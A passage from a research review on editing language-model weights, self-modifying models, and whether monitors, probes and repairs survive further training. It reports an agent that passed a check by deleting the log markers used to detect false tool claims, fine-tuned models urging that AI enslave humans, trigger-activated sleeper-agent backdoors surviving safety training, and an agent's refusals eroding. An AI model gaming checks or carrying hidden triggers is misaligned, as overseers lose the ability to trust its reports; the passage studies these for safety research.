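The theorem follows directly from the definition of R. It shows that weak directions are fragile, meaning that a small push is large compared with what is normally there, but as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that these directions affect the model's output. A later layer that multiplies the weakest direction by 1 receives a change of only 0.001, which may not change the answer however large R is. The smallest measured values may also be partly rounding error, since the strongest σ is about 128 million times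 the weakest and 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

Ren and colleagues report that larger values of R went with worse results over a series of edits. The rank correlation between R and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.20 for AlphaEdit, the latter indistinguishable from zero in their data. The MEMIT correlation is hard to interpret, because R and the damage could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other.

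In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test of which directions matter. They split the directions of Llama 3 8B's MLP weight matrices into ten groups by strength and added a random change of the same size to each group in turn. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced the model's scores on general language tasks, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

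Liu and colleagues found something similar with their editing method, GEDIT, which leaves the most heavily used key directions untouched. At some stages, GEDIT disturbed the stored keys more in total than a rival method did, yet it preserved unrelated facts better. These two experiments concern weights and keys, whereas Ren and colleagues measured hidden states, so they don't refute the theorem. They do suggest that an engineer trying to limit damage should worry more about strong directions than weak ones.

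### The retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues' experiments are a more serious problem for weight editing than their theorem. They had each edited model write out a full answer, and a second language model judged whether it was right. They also included a method called SCR, which leaves the weights alone. It stores the new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones when a question arrives, and adds them to the prompt. These are the scores for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after a series of edits:

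| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scores 15.5 on locality, so the column apparently counts correct answers to unrelated questions. If it measured agreement with the original model, the unedited model would score 100. AlphaEdit roughly halves the 15.5 baseline, and a single ROME edit reduces it to 3.

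SCR beat every weight-editing method on facts and came first in nearly all the tests on events, which involve several connected facts. Weight edits had particular trouble with reasoning models, because an edited model could produce the right next word and then reason its way back to the outdated fact.

Retrieval slows down every answer, because it adds a search and lengthens the prompt. It also leaves the old fact in the weights. That may be fine for a fact that has gone out of date, but it is less clear what text an engineer could store to stop a model from sabotaging code. Ren and colleagues' comparison is therefore strong evidence against using weight edits to update facts, but weaker evidence against using them to repair other faults.

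### Collapse after many edits

A system that keeps revising itself will need more than one repair. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, to apply edits one at a time to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Both methods did steadily more damage to neighbouring facts, but the model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

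Newer methods withstand more edits, but the published limits range from about a hundred edits to 20,000. Zhang and colleagues saw MEMIT collapse almost completely within 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. They then added REVIVE, a filter that removes the part of each update that would disturb the strongest directions in the weights. With it, MEMIT still scored 83% on edit success after 10,000 edits, and they claim stability up to 20,000. Wang and colleagues also tested 20,000 edits and found that earlier methods began to decline significantly after 5,000.

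Editing longer texts into a model causes trouble after far fewer edits. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited whole passages instead of single facts, and all the earlier methods they tried collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. Their own method kept most general abilities within 1% to 2% of the original model's after 500 edits.

These studies measured different things:

| Test | Size of each edit | What counted | Outcome |
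| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit (Suresh and Hariharan) | One fact | New answer more likely than the old | Stable to 3,000 edits, worse after about 5,000 |
| AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, one fact at a time (Liu and colleagues, GEDIT) | One fact | New answer the most likely of all | 0% after 10,000 edits |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, 100 facts a round (Zhang and colleagues) | One fact | Successful edits and general language tasks | 83% success after 10,000 edits |
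| ManiEdit (Liu and colleagues) | A passage | Similarity to the target text and general tasks | General abilities mostly preserved after 500 edits |

The number of facts edited in each round matters a great deal. Editing 10,000 facts in rounds of 100 changes the weights only 100 times, while editing them one by one changes the weights 10,000 times. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B fell to zero on every measure when it edited one fact at a time, but it kept working in rounds of 200. Protecting the most heavily used directions, as GEDIT does, raised AlphaEdit's one-at-a-time success rate from 0% to 77.8%.

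Repairing faults as they turn up is more like editing facts one at a time than editing many at once. An engineer could save the repairs and apply them together, but each fault would then remain in the system until the next batch.

Tests can also miss damage, depending on which ones are chosen. Suresh and Hariharan found that long series of edits harmed models' ordinary reading and reasoning and changed which unsafe requests they refused, although none of the edits concerned safety.

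Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested edits more strictly in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* by running the programs the models wrote. They taught three coding models artificial changes to Python functions, such as a function that now needs an extra argument. A single MEMIT edit cut CodeLlama's success on problems that didn't involve the changed function from 100% to 37%, even with five attempts at each problem. GRACE, which stores corrections outside the weights, kept it at 92%. After successive edits, most combinations of method and model scored close to zero.

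Running the code also showed that many apparent repairs were workarounds. After a GRACE edit, CodeLlama passed 41% of the problems it had originally solved with the function in question. It passed 13% by using the new version of the function and 28% by avoiding the function altogether. A test that checked only the program's output would have counted both as successes.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

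Fine-tuning is a more common way to change a model's behavior, and it can do much wider damage than misplacing a fact. In an extreme case reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

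Betley and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, they used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. Training on these examples didn't make the model broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. In the second, they trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so the misalignment wouldn't have shown up in a locality test that left the phrase out.

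Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. They trained on bad medical advice and other harmful guidance instead of code, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. They also produced it with a single rank-one adapter, which has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit, so even a small update can have broad effects.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the mechanism by comparing sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after narrow fine-tuning that made it misaligned. One feature that became more active was associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Steering the original model towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned model away from it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour. Soligo,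 Turner and colleagues found that a direction from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in others trained on different data. These experiments suggest that narrow training often strengthens a general tendency that the model already represents, which then affects its behaviour wherever the tendency is relevant.

The effects are still uneven from one question to the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that training caused on its own examples and those it caused on the test questions. This resembles what happened to k₂, which moved because it shared a direction with the edited key, although overlap alone doesn't prove that the same thing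 causes both. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere. The predictions may be more useful, because an engineer could use them before training to choose which unrelated questions to test.

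## What happened when language models debugged neural networks themselves?

In most studies of model editing, researchers choose the fault and design the repair method. In November 2026, several groups left much of that work to a language model. A model can find a good edit by diagnosing the fault, and should then be able to predict what the edit will do on inputs it hasn't tried. It can also try edits until one scores well, but then the score may be all anyone knows about the edit. Most of these experiments combined the two approaches.

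### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model fails to repair a natural fault, the only reason may be that no small edit could repair it. Fan and colleagues therefore planted a fault whose location they knew. In a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, they overwrote eight rows of the matrix that the MLP block in layer 30 uses to write to the hidden state. The new values were random noise with 200 times the usual spread of the matrix's weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 maths problems, while the original solved 58.5%.

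The undamaged model debugged the damaged copy. It was told only that the copy contained some corrupted values, but not where or how many. It could run Python code 200 times to read and change the copy's weights, and it had 20 forward passes, each of which ran the copy on a batch of problems or texts. The software blocked gradients and training. Nothing prevented the model from looking for the original weights on disk, but Fan and colleagues checked its code and found that it hadn't.

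| Turn | What the model did | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the copy's graded answers to 64 problems | None right; 30% ran out of tokens, all while repeating themselves |
| 12 | Read the copy's hidden states | Values grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to 225 in the last, so it suspected the earliest layers |
| 14–19 | Edited on that theory, including clipping large weights | In one test, answers running out of tokens rose from 31% to 69% |
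| 23–24 | Divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median | 1,397 in layer 30, and at most 162 in any other matrix |
| 31 | Clipped layers 30 and 0 at five times the median | Answers running out of tokens rose from 37.5% to 81% |
| 33–35 | Clipped 20 matrices at 15 times the median | 25% of answers right |
| 38 | Removed a further change, which had made the copy worse | Back to clipping alone |
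| 41–42 | Tested the edit with longer answers | 26.7% right |

Clipping replaces any weight beyond a limit with the limit itself. The median weight size in the layer-30 matrix is about 0.0072, so a limit of 15 times the median was 0.108. Clipping at this limit reduced the largest damaged weight from 10.1 to 0.108.

The model found the damaged matrix by measuring all the MLP output matrices and most of the attention ones. It found the limit by trial and error. It rejected the stricter limit because of how many answers ran out of tokens, which was a weak reason because the copy's other answers were broken text anyway.

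### A correct diagnosis with too wide an edit

The submitted edit raised the copy's score to 33.0%. Fan and colleagues then tested its parts separately on the same 200 problems:

| Weights | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| With only the 19 other matrices clipped | 0.5% |
| With all 20 matrices clipped, as submitted | 33.0% |
| With only the layer-30 matrix clipped | 55.0% |
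| Undamaged model | 58.5% |

The model correctly identified the faulty matrix, but it also treated the damage as widespread and clipped 19 healthy matrices in the first 11 layers. The extra clipping lost 22 of the 55 points it could have recovered. Healthy matrices also contain some large weights, and these evidently matter. Judging by the spread of the noise, the edit changed at most about 25,000 healthy weights in a model with 27 billion.

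The model's tests had little chance of revealing the mistake because they compared the edited copy with the damaged one, which got every answer wrong. In the last test, the edit corrected 16 answers and broke none, but the damaged copy had no correct answers to break. Comparing the full edit with the layer-30 clip alone would probably have exposed the problem, and the session ended with eight forward passes unused.

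After the edit, the eight rows still contained noise instead of the lost weights, and the noise was about ten times the overall size of the original rows. Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise when designing the fault, and even noise with 60 times the usual spread barely affected accuracy. So once the model had found the matrix, almost any edit that shrank the noise enough would probably have worked.

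The fault was also unusually easy to find, because damage strong enough to break the model produced enormous weights. Noise a tenth as strong would have given a ratio of about 140, lower than the 162 in one of the healthy matrices, though damage that weak didn't measurably reduce accuracy. A fault from training may leave no unusual weights, as with the poisoned model, which differed from the clean one by tiny amounts spread everywhere.

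The repair worked well outside the problems the model had used. On six sets of image questions, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%. The model had tested its edit only on text, so the improvement on images shows that it had removed a general fault rather than just found a setting that suited maths.

### The paired test

A language model chooses tokens partly at random, so its score varies between runs. The score also depends on which problems the model is given, because some are much harder than others. To detect an edit's effect despite this variation, Fan and colleagues tested the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices.

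For each problem i, let dᵢ be the share of answers that the edited version gets right minus the share that the unedited version gets right. With m problems:

average change, d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

standard error = √[sum of (dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1))]

The standard error estimates how much the average change would vary if the researchers drew a different set of problems. As a rule of thumb, a change of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. Here is a small example with two answers to each problem:

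| Problem | Right before the edit | Right after | dᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |

The average gain is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, so four problems aren't enough to rule out chance. This standard error comes from comparing the two scores on each problem. Treating the two columns as unrelated would raise it to about 34 points, because problem 2 is much easier than problem 3. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many problems. Extra answers to the same problem would help less, since they tend to be right or wrong together.

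Even with the same seed and unchanged weights, a model can give different answers. A single answer changing from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence, so the test measures whether more answers improve than get worse.

Trying many edits also makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to help by chance. If the model tests ten edits that have no effect, each on separate problems, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will appear to help by more than two standard errors. In their later sessions, Fan and colleagues hid some practice problems from the model and used them to check only the edit it had settled on.

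### Edits to the model's own weights

The same model also tried to improve its undamaged weights. Nearly all the answers it finished were right, but it often ran out of tokens before finishing. In an early session, it found that its hidden states repeated every 32 tokens in one looping answer. It looked for a direction associated with the loop and weakened that direction in ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked, but not on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

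In another session, the model compared its hidden states on 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u. It then edited the matrices, W, that write to the hidden state in one layer:

new W = W − 0.05uuᵀW

This reduces the matrix's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. The model first made edits of this kind in late layers, where the two sets of answers differed most, but they mostly lowered its score. It then tried layer 8, where the difference was small, and the score rose. The direction came from a measurement, but the model found the layer by trial and error after its theory about where to edit failed. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the practice problems it used for testing, but only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new problems with a larger token budget.

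Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with the reserved check:

| Session | Edit | Change in the check (standard error) | Change on 490 new problems (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Make memory fade faster in 7 layers | +2.5 (1.2) | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Reverse a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 (1.5) | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Make memory fade faster in layer 62 | +0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn |
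| 6 | Make memory fade more slowly in 9 layers | +0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Make memory fade slightly faster in 48 layers | +2.5 (1.2) | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Three-quarters of this model's layers use a "memory", a running summary of earlier text, instead of ordinary attention. In session 8, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in all of those layers. It wrote that long reasoning would be less likely to get stuck if the memory faded faster.

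That explanation may be right, but together the sessions resemble a search. Sessions 1, 5, 6 and 8 all changed how fast the memory fades, by different amounts, in different layers and once in the opposite direction. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but only session 8's edit clearly helped on new problems. Session 2 is better evidence of understanding, because the model measured the direction before changing it. Even there, it settled on a large edit, subtracting five times the original component, which reversed the component and made it four times as large.

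Both successful edits seem to have helped mainly by letting the model finish its answers. Session 8's edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points. In session 2, that share fell by 4.8 points and accuracy rose by 4.0. These figures don't show that the model got any better at mathematics.

Fan and colleagues also stress that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit replaced a less accurate one. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. If session 8 had come before session 2, replacing session 8's edit with session 2's would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%. Only one of the six possible orders of the three submitted edits gives a steady rise. The sessions show that the model can sometimes improve itself, but not that its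 improvements accumulate.

### Smaller models that broke themselves

Three smaller models from the family failed the same tasks. The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that nearly always failed, and it made no edits of its own. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4-billion-weight model tested edits to its own weights 17 times. Each time, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests, like those on the damaged copy, couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

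When the 9-billion-weight model had to repair a damaged copy of itself, it printed the spread of every MLP output matrix. The damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other. This was the evidence the model needed, but it didn't mention or use it.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models become able to repair themselves as they get larger. The evidence comes from one family of models, with only one complete session per task at each of the smaller sizes. Better training or more careful instructions might change the size at which this ability appears.

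### The MIT repair and its critics

Earlier in November, Takehi and his colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that often gets stuck repeating itself. Of its first 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Astra had a Python session and up to 50 rounds of test runs. It traced the loops to a direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 were writing, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

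| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (difficult maths problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Before the edit, the model finished only about 7% of its answers on MATH-500, so its score could hardly have been much higher. After the edit, it finished about 67%, and 48.1% of all its answers were right. The same rise would occur if the model could already solve many of the problems and simply stopped looping.

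Goworek and colleagues cite a critic, Pyke, who made this point within days. Pyke also found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. More randomness can sometimes break a loop without any change to the weights. Reducing loops still counts as a repair, since looping was the fault, but the sixfold rise comes from testing the model at settings that suited it badly.

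Astra's attempt to edit another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, supports the critics. Gemma rarely loops, and Astra could raise its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Takehi and colleagues claim only that the method can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has.

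Astra's account of the Qwen fault is specific, and the improvement on IFEval suggests that the loops had the same cause in several kinds of task. But Astra had many chances to test ideas, and the MIT group ran most of its experiments only once. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a follow-up on two Qwen models, describes its sessions as searches, each with 50 requests to run the model.

*WeightCode* (2026) uses a language model to propose programs that change a network's weights, then selects one based on test results. If none qualifies, the network stays unchanged.

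Researchers could separate the language model's contribution from that of the tests by giving an automatic search the same number of runs and comparing the results. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) addresses this question and proposes an optimisation method that uses only forward passes and no language model.

Astra wrote a Breakout network from scratch in a single reply, with no tools or test runs, so trial and error can't explain the network. Goworek and colleagues repeated this three times, and the networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, and those networks averaged 515. The network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra must have worked from the rules it received.

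The language model did much worse when it couldn't reduce the task to a few rules. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%. Repairing a trained network is often more like recognising digits, because nobody has a short program that describes what the network should do.

### Writing examples into the weights

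A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "hot, cold" and "big, small", it may answer "fast" with "slow". It loses this ability when the examples are removed. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four leading models to make the ability permanent by editing the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million weights.

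The six tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals, translating words into French and adding 7 to a number. Each editor received 16 examples and could run the small model 50 times, without gradients. The instructions didn't mention in-context learning or any theory of how it works.

| Method | Average accuracy on new items |
| --- | --- |
| No examples and no edit | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
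| Fine-tuning on the 16 examples, four methods | 86.5% to 88.2% |
| Edits from the four leading models, finished runs | 88.5% to 93.0% |
| Edits from the same models, including unfinished runs | 80.5% to 92.6% |
| A fixed script for the editors' usual method | 56% to 59% |

In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to add a task vector, which is the shift that the examples cause in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The editor measured this shift by running the small model with and without the examples, then typically reused a few MLP neurons that were almost always inactive. It set their input weights to make them fire on the prompt format and their output weights to add the shift. Claude Fable 5.1's edits typically changed only 8,512 weights.

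These edits are better evidence of understanding than the self-edits. The editors usually named the task vector and measured it before writing it in, so they had a theory of how the edit would work. Skianis and Likas also isolated the readable part of 47 sparse edits, and that part alone preserved the accuracy in 37 of them. The editors also did more than follow a fixed procedure. The scripted version did well on antonyms and capitals but almost completely failed at arithmetic, where the editors adapted their method.

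Some of the accuracy came from the editors' prior knowledge. They added their own examples to their code, and in some runs these covered nearly all the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 supplied examples, Astra's average accuracy fell to 81.0%, below that of the fine-tuned models, while Gemini 4 Argon averaged 85.8%, close to the fine-tuned models.

The edits also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When a question-and-answer format replaced the original "Input" and "Output", accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%. With examples in the prompt, it was still 89%. The new neurons responded to the format rather than the task. When Skianis and Likas showed the editor four wordings and told it that all four would count, average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%. Accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew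 to 8.7 million weights.

In a separate experiment, Gemini received the test questions without the answers, and a sentence describing the task. For antonyms, capitals and translation, it wrote the answers into the model one by one, and the edited model got at most 17% right on questions that Gemini hadn't seen. For the two arithmetic tasks, it built circuits that worked digit by digit and got every unseen number right, but those edits damaged the model's ordinary language. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to 34 after one edit and 752,686 after the other. The second figure is worse than the perplexity of about 150,000 that would result from picking every token at random from Qwen's vocabulary.

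## Do explanations and repairs survive when the system goes on changing itself?

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on models that did not change afterwards. A self-modifying system keeps changing while people examine it. If an audit takes ten days and the system updates itself once a day, auditors who copy the system on day 0 and report on day 10 will describe a version that is ten updates old. If they start the next audit at once, their latest report will always describe a version between 10 and 20 updates old. More auditors working in parallel could produce a report every day, but each report would still be ten updates late. Tandon and colleagues' model updates after every 1,000 tokens. If it read 1,000 tokens a second, it would make 864,000 updates during a ten-day audit.

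An old report is still useful if updates rarely change what it describes. If each update had a 1% chance of making a finding false, the finding would have about a 10% chance of being false after ten updates and a 63% chance after a hundred. Nobody knows the real rate for a system that revises itself in use, but experiments have tested how well tools, repairs and behaviour survive further training.

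### Probes on a successor model

Probes have held up best. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The 450 training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of the same base model: the original developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by its R1 model.

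His measure, AUC, is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the original models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation of the direction from harmless to harmful | 31° to 35° | 17° to 34° |
| Change in AUC on the same kind of prompt | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
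| Change in AUC on prompts from other sources | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

If a 30° rotation were the only change, and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. On the reasoning models, the probes kept more, 88% to 98%. A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change its reading. Some of the rotation was probably of that kind.

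However, AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, and a monitor also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding requests on the original models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An engineer who reuses a probe should therefore reset its threshold, which requires new labelled examples.

These tests also cover a single step from one model to the next, and a broad property that many prompts share. Tsatsos cites work on a narrower target by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who looked for directions that reveal when a planted trigger is active. Those directions worked on other models with the same base but not on models with a different base.

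### Sparse autoencoders that go out of date

A sparse autoencoder is more exposed to change than a probe because it has to reconstruct the whole activation. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, through five generations, each trained only on text from the one before. This kind of training makes models worse, which is called model collapse. To separate model collapse from the effect of longer training, they also trained matching copies on real text for the same number of steps. By the fifth generation, the self-trained model's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of its matching copy for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

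An autoencoder trained on the original Pythia fitted each generation less well than the last. In Gemma, the damage was slight in an early layer and large in a late one. A two-dimensional example shows why an old dictionary fails. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it, and a dictionary with a single feature captures the first direction. Its average squared error is 1. If training rotates the whole pattern by an angle θ, the old dictionary's error becomes:

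1 + 3 sin²θ

At 30° that is 1.75, and retraining the dictionary brings it back to 1.

Retraining the dictionary also restored most of the reconstruction quality in the experiment, but in Pythia it didn't restore the usefulness of single features. Suppose the direction for "French" is (1, 0), and the original dictionary has one feature along it and another along (0, 1). A retrained dictionary might have features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). It reconstructs every activation just as well, but "French" now registers as 0.71 on both features. A probe that uses all the features can still detect "French", but an engineer looking for a single feature that represents it won't find one. Gupte and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia but not consistently in Gemma, and they trained each sequence of models only once.

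Milder training does less harm. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version itself. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature using a dictionary from GPT-4o's base model, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes applying that dictionary to later versions.

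Reinforcement learning may change a model even less. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a model with 1.5 billion weights through 13 checkpoints as it learned mathematics. Most of the change was in about ten features, mainly for formatting such as step breaks, and the largest shift was almost five times as great in a late layer as in an early one. They trained one dictionary on all the checkpoints, which works for investigating changes afterward but not for monitoring them live, because the later versions don't exist yet.

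Training a new dictionary for every version makes the versions hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for the same model can differ in most of their features, so a new feature might come from the dictionary rather than the update. *From Weights to Features* (2026) and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) avoid this by keeping the base model's dictionary fixed and measuring how far each feature moves from its original value. But a fixed dictionary has no entry for a feature that the model develops later, so the engineer would see it only as reconstruction error or an odd mixture of old features.

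### Repairs that stay while the fault comes back

A repair can remain in the weights after it has stopped working. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes building steering directions into models' weights and then fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where the behaviour largely returned to what it had been before.

The six-weight network can do the same. The earlier repair lowered its answer for (4, 1) from 7.59 to 6.50 by reducing one weight to 0.907. Suppose later training on something else raises the first neuron's output weight from 1.58 to 1.89. The answer for (4, 1) goes back up to 7.60, although the repaired weight is still 0.907. Anyone who compared that weight with the repair log would conclude the repair was intact, so testing after every update has to include the original fault.

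Fine-tuning can also weaken edits to a model's facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited five language models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned them in three ways. The edits decayed by widely varying amounts, and AlphaEdit's decayed more than MEMIT's. Similarly, when Zweiger and colleagues trained SEAL, which writes its own training data, on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though not as badly as in the collapses that follow long series of direct edits. SEAL did better when trained on 200 passages in one round, answering 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% when trained on a single passage.

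Deliberately removed knowledge can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger found that later training could restore 88% of a model's earlier accuracy on facts that current methods had supposedly removed, so those methods had mostly hidden the facts. Safety training can also wear off unintentionally. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on harmless instructions in 2023, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%.

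Some faults last longer than repairs. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. One likely reason is that training mostly changes the parts of a model that are active. In the six-weight network, for example, the first training step did not change the second neuron's weights because that neuron's output was zero. Training may therefore miss a dormant fault, while every update can alter a repair to a part in regular use.

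### Changes in behaviour under self-revision

Stroganov's run, in which GPT-4o rewrote its system prompt through 101 transitions, is the longest series of self-written instructions in this literature so far. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words, but roughly 30% of its distinct words were new each time. GPT-4o described version 50 as a "significant improvement" in empathy and ethics, but it had kept the same eight sections and changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded".

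To test whether such changes affected behaviour, Stroganov had GPT-4o answer the same question under the old and new prompts for 20 of the transitions. GPT-4o then compared the two answers in both orders, without labels showing which prompt had produced which. In all 20 cases it chose a different answer when the order was reversed, so it showed no reliable preference. With a sample this small, about a dozen of the 101 transitions could still have made a noticeable difference, at 95% confidence. Each test also compared neighbouring versions, and a hundred changes that are too small to notice can add up to a large one. Comparing the first prompt with the last would be a better test for drift.

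GPT-5.1's prompts got worse, mostly because longer prompts produced wordier and vaguer answers. Its new prompts lost eight comparisons with their predecessors, won three and tied seven. In 631 notes on their own improvements, the models never considered that a difference in a single test conversation might be chance. They kept writing that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, which is mildly reassuring, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models were honest.

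Other self-improving agents have become less safe. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that stores its past work and consults it on new tasks. The agent refused 99% of harmful coding requests before it built up this memory and 54% afterwards. Its weights did not change, so comparing them before and after would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

An agent can also change the test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked their Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have run tools that they hadn't. They detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone.

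### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the data a system learns from can fail to reveal what it will learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the ordinary copy for its favourite animal, the answer was "owl" about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time after.

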